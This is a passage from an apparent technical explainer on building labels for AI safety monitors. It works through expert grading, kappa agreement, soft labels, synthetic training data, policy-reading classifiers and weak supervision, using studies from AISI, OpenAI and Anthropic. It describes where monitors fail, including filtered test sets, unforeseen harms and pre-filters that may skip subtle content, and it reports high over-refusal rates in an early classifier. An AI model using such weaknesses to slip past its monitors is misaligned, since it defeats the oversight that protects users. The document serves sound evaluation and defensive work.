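An expert who says only "15%" could mean any of these things, and the table shows how much the difference matters. Lohn suggests that some disputes about AI risk may come from this ambiguity. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and differed only in how strong they thought the evidence against a catastrophe was. He proposes that policymakers find out by continuing to ask for a probability but also asking how strong the evidence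 is both for and against the event.

The method replaces one uncheckable number with several. Nobody has measured the experts' reliability, put here at 30%, and multiplying assumes that their evidence is independent. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of geometric pooling, which gives a Belief of only 5.2%. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that the new figures may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, which experts have more practice using. His main aim is to communicate uncertainty better.

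Anyone who has to act on the figures still needs a threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. On a simple comparison of costs, it is worth buying if the loss is more than 5% likely. If the Belief is 7.6% and the Plausibility is 59%, both are above the threshold, so the company can buy the safeguard without choosing between them. If they are 3% and 32%, the threshold falls between them. A cautious company would act on the Plausibility and buy the safeguard, while one that wanted proof before spending money would act on the Belief and not buy it. Lohn warns that the two figures are not always limits on the probability when experts conflict, so even this comparison is rough.

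A wide gap can still be a reason for the company to pay for more evidence first, such as a trial like Active Site's. Similarly, if a fraud investigator finds little evidence that a single message is a scam and little evidence that it is honest, the company can ask for the sender's other messages before anyone labels it.

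## Labels from experts who grade examples

A monitor needs judgments on individual items, even when experts have carefully estimated how likely a harm is. The most direct way to get them is to ask experts to grade each item. If the harm is rare, somebody has to find or invent the items first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this in 2025 for harmful personal advice and published enough detail to trace the labels from the first rubric to a working monitor.

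### How the institute made its labels

The institute was preparing a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK would each spend 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, most of them about their health, career or relationships. It wanted a monitor that would stop harmful advice before a participant could read it, but real examples were too scarce to train one. At the rate the trial later found, experts would have had to read about 1.1 million replies to collect 1,000 potentially harmful ones. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, describe how the institute made examples to order instead:

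1. Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, wrote rubrics for medicine, mental health, relationships and careers. The rubrics ran from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), depending on how far the advice departed from best practice and how much physical or psychological harm it could do. The advisers also drafted sample scenarios for each level.
2. GPT-4 used this material to write 6,707 examples, each with a user's question, a reply and an intended harm level.
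3. Two experts graded each reply separately. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert graded the reply without seeing the first two grades.
4. The researchers discarded the grades of experts who agreed too little with their colleagues. The final level was the third expert's grade if there was one, and otherwise the remaining grade or the rounded average of the two.
5. They removed 423 replies on which the grades were far apart.
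6. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on most of the remaining replies and kept 550 for testing.

The trained model assigned the right level out of five 70% of the time, and most of its wrong answers were close to the right level. But a monitor has to either allow or block a reply, so the researchers trained a second version to separate safe replies (levels 0 and 1) from harmful ones (levels 3 and 4), leaving out level 2. This version was right 96% of the time, and the institute used it in the trial.

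### How far the experts agreed

Luettgau and colleagues measured agreement between the graders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each label, then:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

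Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare harms. Suppose two fraud investigators each flag 20 of 1,000 messages as scams, but only five messages are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 965 that neither flagged, or 97% of the messages. Two people who each flagged 20 messages at random would agree on about 96%, because neither would flag most of the messages. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.23, which reflects that the investigators mostly flagged different messages.

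The institute's graders reached a kappa of 0.35 for medicine, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. If two graders used all five levels equally often, they would agree by chance on 20% of replies. A kappa of 0.35 would then mean that they gave the same grade to 48% of replies, and a kappa of 0.11 would mean 29%. The experts' grades were probably closer than these figures suggest, because the basic version of kappa treats grades of 3 and 4 as the same disagreement as grades of 0 and 4, and Luettgau and colleagues mention no allowance for near misses. Even so, qualified graders using a rubric written by their peers agreed only slightly more often than chance in mental health.

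The cut-off for keeping a grader was an overall kappa of 0.21. It probably removed the most graders in mental health, where the average kappa was below that. If one of a reply's two graders was removed, the other's opinion became the label, unless a third expert had ruled on it. Low agreement can mean a grader is careless, but it can also mean the grader sees a danger the others miss. The cut-off doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither does the Dawid–Skene algorithm.

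### What the 96% measures

The 96% is the classifier's accuracy on 440 replies that experts had found comparatively easy to grade. A reply graded 0, 3 and 3, for example, would have been excluded, even though the third expert had given a ruling. Luettgau and colleagues reasoned that a model would struggle to learn cases that experts could not settle. That is a sensible reason to keep such cases out of training, but the test replies came from the same filtered pool, so the 96% does not measure how well the classifier handles disputed advice.

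Leaving out level 2 also made the task easier. The full test set had 110 replies at each level, so the two-way test dropped 110 replies. Real conversations contain level 2 replies, and the institute's stated rule was to flag anything above level 1, so the classifier had to judge a kind of reply it had never trained on. If it had got only half of the missing 110 right, its accuracy would have been about 87%. Merging the levels explains much of the jump from 70% to 96%, because confusing level 3 with level 4 counts as a mistake only on the five-level task.

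GPT-4o scored 93% on the same two-way test without any training on the experts' labels. The difference between 93% and 96% is about 13 replies. The labels did help the small Llama model, which had scored 77% before training, and a small model is cheaper to run on every message. But a general-purpose model already gave the experts' answer in most of the test cases, so the score is weak evidence about knowledge that only the experts had.

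GPT-4 wrote each reply to match an intended level, and its "severely harmful" replies may have a recognisable style, which may also have helped the classifier. This could partly explain why the classifier matched the final five-level label 70% of the time, when two experts probably agreed on a grade less than half the time. Averaging the grades and removing disputes would also have made the final labels more consistent than any one expert's.

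Finally, half of the test replies were harmful, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the trial. Of 10,000 replies in real use, about nine would be potentially harmful, and if the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 400 false alarms. The institute could tolerate these because GPT-4o wrote another reply whenever the monitor flagged one. False alarms would be much more expensive for a company whose staff had to read every flagged message.

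### The monitor at work

During the trial, the monitor screened every reply before the participant saw it. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that 0.09% of all GPT-4o replies were potentially harmful. Without the monitor, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The review covered only flagged replies, so the 0.09% excludes any harmful replies the monitor missed. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that the trial involved one short conversation per person, mostly about minor problems, and provides no evidence about people in crisis or about months of use.

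The trial also cannot show whether the advice that experts consider harmful actually hurts people, which is the construct gap again. The monitor withheld every reply it flagged, so nobody can know what would have happened to those 22 people if they had seen the replies. They might well have acted on them, since about three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

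### Clinicians at OpenAI

In work published in October 2025, OpenAI also had clinicians grade replies when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors did one or more tasks, such as writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies and advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide, self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

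OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This is raw agreement, so we can't compare it with the institute's kappas without knowing how often clinicians gave each verdict. The kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they called half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28, about as low as the institute's figures, if they called a fifth undesirable.

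In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates, which are not counts made by the 170 clinicians, depend on judging whether a user's messages show such signs. The agreement figure is for judgements of ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI gives none for whether a user's messages show signs of mania. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

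Experts' labels also depend on how much of a conversation they see. The institute's monitor gave a verdict on each reply. In later work on ChatGPT's handling of risk, OpenAI notes that signs of danger can be spread across several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation. A clinician who sees only the message "I've given my cat to my sister" has no reason to flag it, but might do so after reading the previous week's messages. Experts who see too little of the conversation may agree perfectly that an item is harmless, and kappa will not reveal the problem.

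### Noise or information

The institute treated disagreement between experts mainly as noise to remove. The alternative is to record the split in a soft label.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he feels better and wants to stop taking his antidepressant. The chatbot suggests reducing the dose over two weeks and calling a doctor if the symptoms return. Two of three clinicians grade the reply as harmful because he should speak to a doctor first, and the third grades it as safe because reducing the dose gradually is reasonable. A majority vote gives the hard label 1 ("harmful"). The soft label is 0.67, the fraction of clinicians who graded the reply as harmful.

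The loss is the measure of the gap between score and label that training reduces. For two categories, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If *y* is the label and *q* is the classifier's score:

loss = −[*y* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *q*)]

| Classifier's score for "harmful" | Loss with the hard label (1) | Loss with the soft label (0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
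| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so training moves the classifier towards certainty about a reply the clinicians disagreed about. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.67. If the classifier already gives the reply 0.90, training on the hard label raises that score, while training on the soft label lowers it. If the team deletes the reply, its score will depend on whichever other examples it resembles.

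A team can get the same effect as the soft label by including the reply three times, twice as "harmful" and once as "safe", because the average loss over the three copies equals the loss with the soft label. So a team that keeps every grader's verdict in its training set is already using soft labels, even if it never calculates them.

Whether to use a soft label depends on why the graders disagreed. If the third clinician misread "two weeks" as "two months", the team should correct the grade, because a soft label would teach the classifier a doubt that no careful reader would have. If he has treated many patients who stopped safely on a similar schedule, his verdict contains information the other two lack, and deleting it would make the profession look more certain than it is. He may also put more weight on a patient's freedom to decide, a difference in values that more evidence will not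 remove. The team then has to choose a policy, and a label of 0.67 only puts off the choice until somebody sets the monitor's threshold.

Kappa cannot separate these cases because it measures how much graders disagree but not the causes. Having the same experts regrade some of the replies a few weeks later can help. If graders often contradict their own earlier grades, much of the disagreement is noise. If they are consistent with themselves but differ from one another, the disagreement is probably about knowledge, values or the meaning of the rubric. The written reasons that structured elicitation already collects help to distinguish these three causes.

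Soft labels also need more graders than most projects can afford. With two graders per item, a soft label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If two thirds of all clinicians would call the antidepressant reply harmful, two clinicians picked at random will both say "harmful" 44% of the time, split 44% of the time and both say "safe" 11% of the time. The label for a single reply is therefore a rough estimate of how clinicians are divided, though the errors partly cancel out over thousands of similar replies.

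The case for keeping disagreement is stronger than usual for rare and new harms, because experts are most likely to disagree about cases the rubric did not foresee. A rule that deletes disputed items will therefore tend to delete the first examples of something new. Such a rule removed about 6% of the institute's replies, plus all of level 2 in the two-way version. A team that stores every grade can still decide later to treat some of the disagreement as noise.

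### A category that every model failed to learn

Labels are sometimes inconsistent because the category itself has no clear boundary. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) may have found such a case. They wanted safety classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so they trained small models on about 97,000 prompts that Llama Guard 3, a larger safety classifier from Meta, had sorted into "safe" and seven categories of harm. They then tested all the models on 6,361 prompts from public test sets that came with their own labels.

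Every model did badly on "harmful advice", one of the seven categories. Over the whole test, the F1 score for this category was roughly 0.20. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category) with sensitivity, and its maximum is 1. The models found only about one in seven of the harmful advice prompts and mostly labelled the rest as safe or as "illicit acts". The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard did as badly as a network with 4 million parameters.

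da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition. Their category covered bad medical, legal and financial advice, as in a public standard they had adopted, but also any other harm that takes the form of advice. Advice on how to launder money is then both harmful advice and an illicit act, while other harmful advice reads like ordinary advice. They propose going back to the narrower definition and filing advice on how to commit an act under the act itself.

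Their explanation is plausible, but the failure of so many models is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The small models had all learned from Llama Guard, so they would have inherited its weaknesses. Apart from Llama Guard itself, the only model that had not learned from it was a smaller Llama Guard. The test labels are also uncertain, because the researchers converted them from other category systems and did not check the result against human judgement. On the part of the test taken from the public standard, models scored 0.29 to 0.42 on harmful advice, slightly better on average than on illicit acts. These scores are well above the 0.20 for harmful advice on the whole test, which fits the idea that the broader definition lowered the scores considerably, though this part contained only 76 examples of harmful advice.

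The institute's classifier shows that a model can learn a category called "harmful advice" under other conditions. The institute's experts defined the levels separately for each field, and the classifier only had to separate safe replies from harmful ones, with borderline cases removed. The classifiers in the later study had to choose among seven overlapping categories, on test sets that kept any borderline cases. Before training, a team can check for overlap between categories by asking a few experts to grade a hundred examples with the draft rubric. If many of their disagreements are between the same two categories, the rubric needs work. In the later study, a language model labelled all the training prompts, so there were no disagreements between experts that could have revealed such a problem.

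### Experts who check a model's labels

If expert time is scarce, a team can let language models do the grading and use experts only to check it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for finance, medicine and law in *EXPGUARD*, looking for requests that seem harmless to anyone without professional knowledge. One example asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help hiding risk.

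The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms, and GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless requests about them. Three language models from different companies then labelled each item as one of 13 kinds of harm or as "unharmful". The researchers kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose the same category. They also dropped any item whose label contradicted the purpose it was written for, so this data set, like the institute's, lost some of its hardest cases.

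Human experts checked only the finance items, which made up 964 of the test set's 2,275. The experts were three bank employees who co-wrote the study. Kappa between their labels and the models' labels was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for replies. Choi and colleagues take this agreement as support for the medicine and law labels too, though no doctor or lawyer had checked those.

The high kappa doesn't show that language models are better graders than the institute's clinicians. The bankers saw the models' verdict next to each item, so they may have anchored on it. They also followed a simple rule, under which a request was unsafe only if it clearly asked for something illegal. That rule works better for money laundering than for medicine, where dangerous advice is often legal. The clinicians, by contrast, had to place advice on a five-level scale without seeing anyone else's answer.

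The classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 93.3% on requests, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, a strong general-purpose classifier. When trained without the specialised examples, the classifier scored 85.3%, so those examples helped on this test. But the same three models labelled both the training and test items, so some of the advantage may come from learning those models' labelling patterns.

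One reply in the data explained how to profit from the short delays with which prices reach different currency markets. Alibaba's Qwen model labelled it as fraud because such trading may break market rules. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude labelled it as harmless, and Claude's reason was that this is a recognised trading strategy. A majority vote labels the reply as harmless, but it hides this disagreement and doesn't establish when such trading is allowed, which someone who works in currency trading could explain.

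### Language models as the only graders

Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of clinicians in *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling*. They studied spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that weakens children's muscles. Doctors divide it into three types by severity, taking the child's age into account. A child who can sit but not stand may be developing normally at eight months, but not at three years.

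The researchers turned records of children's movement skills into short texts and asked a language model which of two labels fitted better. There were four possible labels, the three types and "presymptomatic", and the model compared every pair. This let the researchers check its answers in two ways without knowing the correct labels. They looked for contradictions, such as the model preferring both type 1 and type 3 to type 2 for the same child, which fits no single point on the scale. They also repeated each question with the two labels in reverse order.

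| Grader | Answers free of contradictions | Same result in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.9% | 92.7% |

The smallest model was hardly better than chance, while Gemma-4-31B was mostly consistent. Its stated uncertainty was also far higher for the answers that changed with the order of the labels. An organiser could use the same checks on harm levels by asking whether a reply is closer to level 1 or level 3, then asking again with the levels in reverse order. The checks take little effort and can rule out a bad grader before it has labelled thousands of items.

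Neither check can show that a consistent grader is right. A model that calls every mention of stopping medication harmful would pass both perfectly. Schächter and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that any systematic errors in the model's labels will be learned by the next model trained on them. They suggest giving uncertain labels less weight or using softer labels. But a soft label made this way would reflect one model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with where clinicians disagree.

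The study did have an independent check of a kind, because the patient registry had separately recorded when children reached milestones such as walking. The researchers used the labels to guide a second model, which summarises each child's condition in a few numbers, and then tried to predict from those numbers whether the child would sit, stand or walk within a year. For walking, guidance from the best-performing grader reduced the Brier score from 0.087 to 0.064, which suggests that the labels contained real medical information.

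A new AI harm may have no later milestone to predict, but the organiser can still have experts grade a random sample of the items that a language model has labelled, including those it labelled with high confidence. The experts should grade the items before they see the model's labels. The bankers who checked the finance items could not do this.

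## Labels from expert rules, risk indicators and probabilities

An expert may grade a few dozen items in an hour. If she spends that hour writing down what makes an item harmful, a computer can use her notes to label thousands. She might write a list of warning signs, a full policy or a few rough rules, or only estimate how common the harm is. Each of these saves expert time but adds an assumption that grading the items would not need.

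### Warning signs of nuclear weapons work

Nuclear weapons are a difficult subject for labelling because neither side can show the other its evidence. Government experts must keep much of what they know secret, and an AI company has to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that they had built a monitor for conversations about nuclear weapons, in five steps:

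1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, which means they tried to get dangerous answers out of it.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators. These separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list so that it could legally share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
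4. It used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the test.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

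The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed weapons prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of weapons prompts, and these misses were 3.8% of all labels, weapons prompts must have made up about 73% (3.8 / 5.2) of the test. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts, too few to show how often the monitor would wrongly flag people in daily use.

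This method assumes that people who want help with a weapon will show the indicators on the list, and that synthetic prompts express them the way real users would. The test could not check either assumption, because the indicators, the example prompts and the final verdicts all came from the same agency. The list may also omit some indicators because they are secret.

Anthropic then ran the monitor on part of Claude's real traffic and reports that it performed well, but gives no error rates. The monitor wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The monitor also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, but the red teamers had made their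 prompts deliberately worrying, and a real weapons builder might be less obvious.

There is little else to compare the indicators with. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven areas it covers include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The report includes only the most notable cases, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody tried to misuse AI for nuclear weapons.

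Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic's announcement partly answers this by saying that models need watching because they are becoming more capable. Outsiders can't tell how much Claude knew, because Anthropic did not disclose the findings of NNSA's pilot tests (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Khlaaf's objection is about whether the classifier prevents harm, and even if it doesn't, its labels could still correctly identify which users are looking for help with a weapon.

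### Training examples written from categories

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also learn from synthetic examples, and the company has published much more about how it labels them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the monitor should and should not block. In their chemical weapons example, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medications.

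A language model without the usual safety training writes requests for every category, and then both harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes replies that are refusals. Software then varies the texts, for example by translating or paraphrasing them, and each variation keeps its original's label. The researchers also add ordinary harmless conversations that they collected from contractors rather than users. The label of each synthetic item follows from what the researchers asked the model to write, so nobody has to grade the items one by one.

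This assumes that the model writes what it was asked for, which it doesn't always do. Sharma and colleagues warn that refusals and off-topic replies can degrade the classifier if they stay in the training data. They also left out one batch of supposedly benign examples because it was too similar to the harmful categories.

The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones. When Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier without them, it blocked far fewer harmful requests at the same rate of false alarms, even though the ordinary conversations were still in the training data. They explain that the classifier had not learned where harmless chemistry ends. It probably gave harmless questions higher scores, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, which let more harmful requests through.

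This classifier is only meant to catch chemical weapons, so its "harmless" categories include other harms, such as making a fake ID and running a phishing scam. A company that reused the data for a general monitor would train it to label fraud as harmless.

An early version of the system, which covered a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless categories, reset the thresholds and made other changes, and the refusal rate for the same range of weapons fell to about 1.7%. The classifier for chemical weapons alone added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it raised false alarms much more often on harmless questions closer to the topic of chemical weapons. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science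 questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem was the small classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which learned from data made in the same way. One change is that it judges a reply together with the request that led to it. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any requests that were truly harmful, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and it doesn't measure what the monitor missed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

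*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available monitor built on the same principle, explains that prompts a language model writes freely tend to be clean and uniform, so a monitor can look more accurate on them than it will be on real messages. Its developers therefore imitate the style of real messages. For each harmful subcategory, they also generate a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so the monitor can't tell the two apart by keywords alone. For money laundering, one prompt might ask how to hide the source of cash, and the other how a bank's compliance team can spot the same trick.

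On average across seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers reviewed the remaining errors and attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. They may be right, but they were judging their own monitor, and differences between their written policies and the tests' labelling rules would also look like wrong labels.

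No set of categories can settle cases where the answer depends on who is asking, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist could send the same question about a virus. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that it refuses a broad range of requests about chemical and biological weapons and exempts some users after checking them by hand. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. In effect, Anthropic labels the topic as harmful and deals with the user's identity separately.

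### A policy that the monitor reads

A company can also skip the training examples and have a language model judge each item directly against the written policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for this purpose that anyone can download. A user supplies a policy and a message, and the model works through the policy before giving a verdict with reasons.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the model, which reads the policy directly, with an ordinary classifier, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. If the policy changes, the company has to retrain an ordinary classifier, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard only needs the new text. OpenAI has found that the method works especially well when harms are emerging or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a company has too few examples to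 train one, and when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

This works well for new harms that someone has foreseen. A company with a model like this could have turned Østergaard's 2023 warning about chatbots and delusions into a paragraph of policy and started looking for matching conversations the same day.

This method still uses expert labels, but earlier, when the model is trained. OpenAI first developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, OpenAI gave the tool policies and items to judge, and rewarded verdicts that matched those of human experts. Using such a model on a new harm assumes that its skill at applying old policies carries over to a new one, and that the new policy's wording is clear enough to decide the case.

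OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of three tests. In one, the models had to judge each item under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The other two used public collections of messages, and OpenAI reports F1 scores for them.

| Model | All policies right | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
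| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger model's starting point | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column make the models look less accurate than they are on a single policy, because a model must get every policy right at once. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. The extra training clearly helped with several policies at once, but it added less than three points to the larger model's score on either public set. Both sets mostly contain familiar kinds of harmful content, so they don't test OpenAI's claim that the method suits emerging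 harms.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The method therefore makes most sense while labels are scarce. A company could start with a written policy, have experts grade some of the items the model flags and some it doesn't, and train an ordinary classifier once there are enough labels.

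The other limitation is that safety reasoning needs a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model will read. This could bring back the original problem, because the classifiers may not select a new harm that looks like ordinary conversation. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include made-up content that does not reflect the policy, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that the model applied the right rules.

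Experts can make a policy easier to apply by splitting a judgement into parts. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* does this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Irregular, a security company, has experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on five points:

- how much of an attack the reply would carry out
- how much harm could result
- how much technical skill the reply provides
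- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

A policy then combines the ratings. A very strict one might allow a request only if the risk is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate. In Irregular's example, a user asks an AI agent to collect passwords from a cloud system and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused or complied depending on the reason the user gave. The experts ignored the stated reason and rated the risk moderate and the benefit limited, so the strict policy would block the request whatever the reason. Irregular points out that this policy would also block many useful requests.

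If the company later relaxes its policy, it can calculate new labels from the old ratings without asking the experts again. But Irregular says that automating the ratings would require training data labelled by experts, so this method still needs experts to grade, although it changes what they grade.

### Rough rules that check each other

Experts often know signs of harm that are useful but unreliable. A fraud investigator may know that scams tend to promise guaranteed returns, although some honest but careless advertisers do the same. Weak supervision combines many such rough rules into labels. *Snorkel* (2017) introduced a system in which experts write each rule as a short program called a labelling function. The function labels an item as harmful or harmless, or returns no label if the rule doesn't apply. The system estimates how reliable each rule is, combines the rules' outputs into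 labels and trains a classifier on them.

It can estimate reliability without knowing any true labels, much as the Dawid–Skene algorithm does for human graders. Suppose the fraud investigator writes three rules for messages about investments:

- Rule A: it is a scam if it promises guaranteed returns.
- Rule B: it is a scam if it asks for payment in cryptocurrency.
- Rule C: it is a scam if it tells the reader to act today.

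Each rule labels a message "harmless" if the sign is absent. Assume for now that the rules make their mistakes independently and that each is as accurate on scams as on harmless messages. Two rules agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, then:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

This becomes simpler if we measure each rule's "edge" over a coin toss, which is 2 × accuracy − 1. A coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect rule has an edge of 1. Rearranging the formula gives:

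2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of one rule) × (edge of the other)

Suppose the company runs the rules on 10,000 messages and finds these rates of agreement.

| Rules | Agreement | Product of their edges |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only A's edge, squared:

(edge of A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

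A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. An edge of −0.8 would have the same square, so the company has to assume that its rules are right more often than not.

The accuracies determine how much each answer should count. If A labels a message "scam", the odds of a scam rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. A "scam" label from B multiplies the odds by 4, and one from C multiplies them by 2.33. A "harmless" label divides the odds by the same factor for each of them. The final odds also depend on how common scams are.

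| Rules that label the message "scam" | Chance of a scam if 10% of messages are scams | Chance if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | 46% |
| A and B | 63% | 13% |
| A and C | 37% | 5% |
| B and C | 10% | 1% |
| A only | 10% | 1% |

A majority vote would treat the first four rows alike. Given their estimated accuracies, B and C together provide about as much evidence as A alone. The company can use the percentages as soft labels to train a classifier on the full text of the messages. The classifier may then learn other features of scams, such as typical phrases, and recognise some scam messages that no rule caught.

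As with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the weak point is the assumption that the rules make mistakes independently. Suppose that honest cryptocurrency traders often tell readers to act today, so B and C tend to be wrong about the same messages. B and C might then agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, although neither has become more accurate. The same calculation would put B's accuracy at 97% and C's at 82%, while A's estimated accuracy would fall to 75%, making the best of the three rules look like the worst. The company can reduce this danger by writing rules that use different kinds of evidence, such as the wording, the sender's account and the payment details, and by having experts grade a small sample.

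The example also assumes that each rule is equally accurate on scams and harmless messages. If a harm is rare, a rule that wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages will produce far more false alarms than real cases. Rules for rare harms therefore need to be narrow, and should give no answer when the sign they look for is absent.

*Snorkel* reports that its training sets approached the quality of large hand-labelled sets in uses where people could compare the two, for example in medicine. A new harm may have no hand-labelled set for comparison, and experts can write rules only for signs they already expect.

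### Probabilities for a whole kind of harm

A panel of forecasters may give the company only a probability, such as a 10% chance that a bank will lose $100 million to voice-cloning scams. To turn that into an expected number of scam messages, the company has to ask the panel about the steps in between. Suppose the panel expects 50 gangs to use the company's chatbot next year and each to write 400 scam messages. That makes 20,000 messages, and if the chatbot handles 10 million messages that year, the expected prevalence is 0.2%. Both of the panel's answers are guesses, and if each is double the true figure, the estimated prevalence will be four times the true one.

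The company can use an expected prevalence to plan its labelling. At 0.2%, experts would have to read about 25,000 random messages to find 50 scams, so searching for likely cases or inventing them probably makes more sense. The company can also use the estimate as the starting point for weak supervision, where the choice between 10% and 1% made a large difference.

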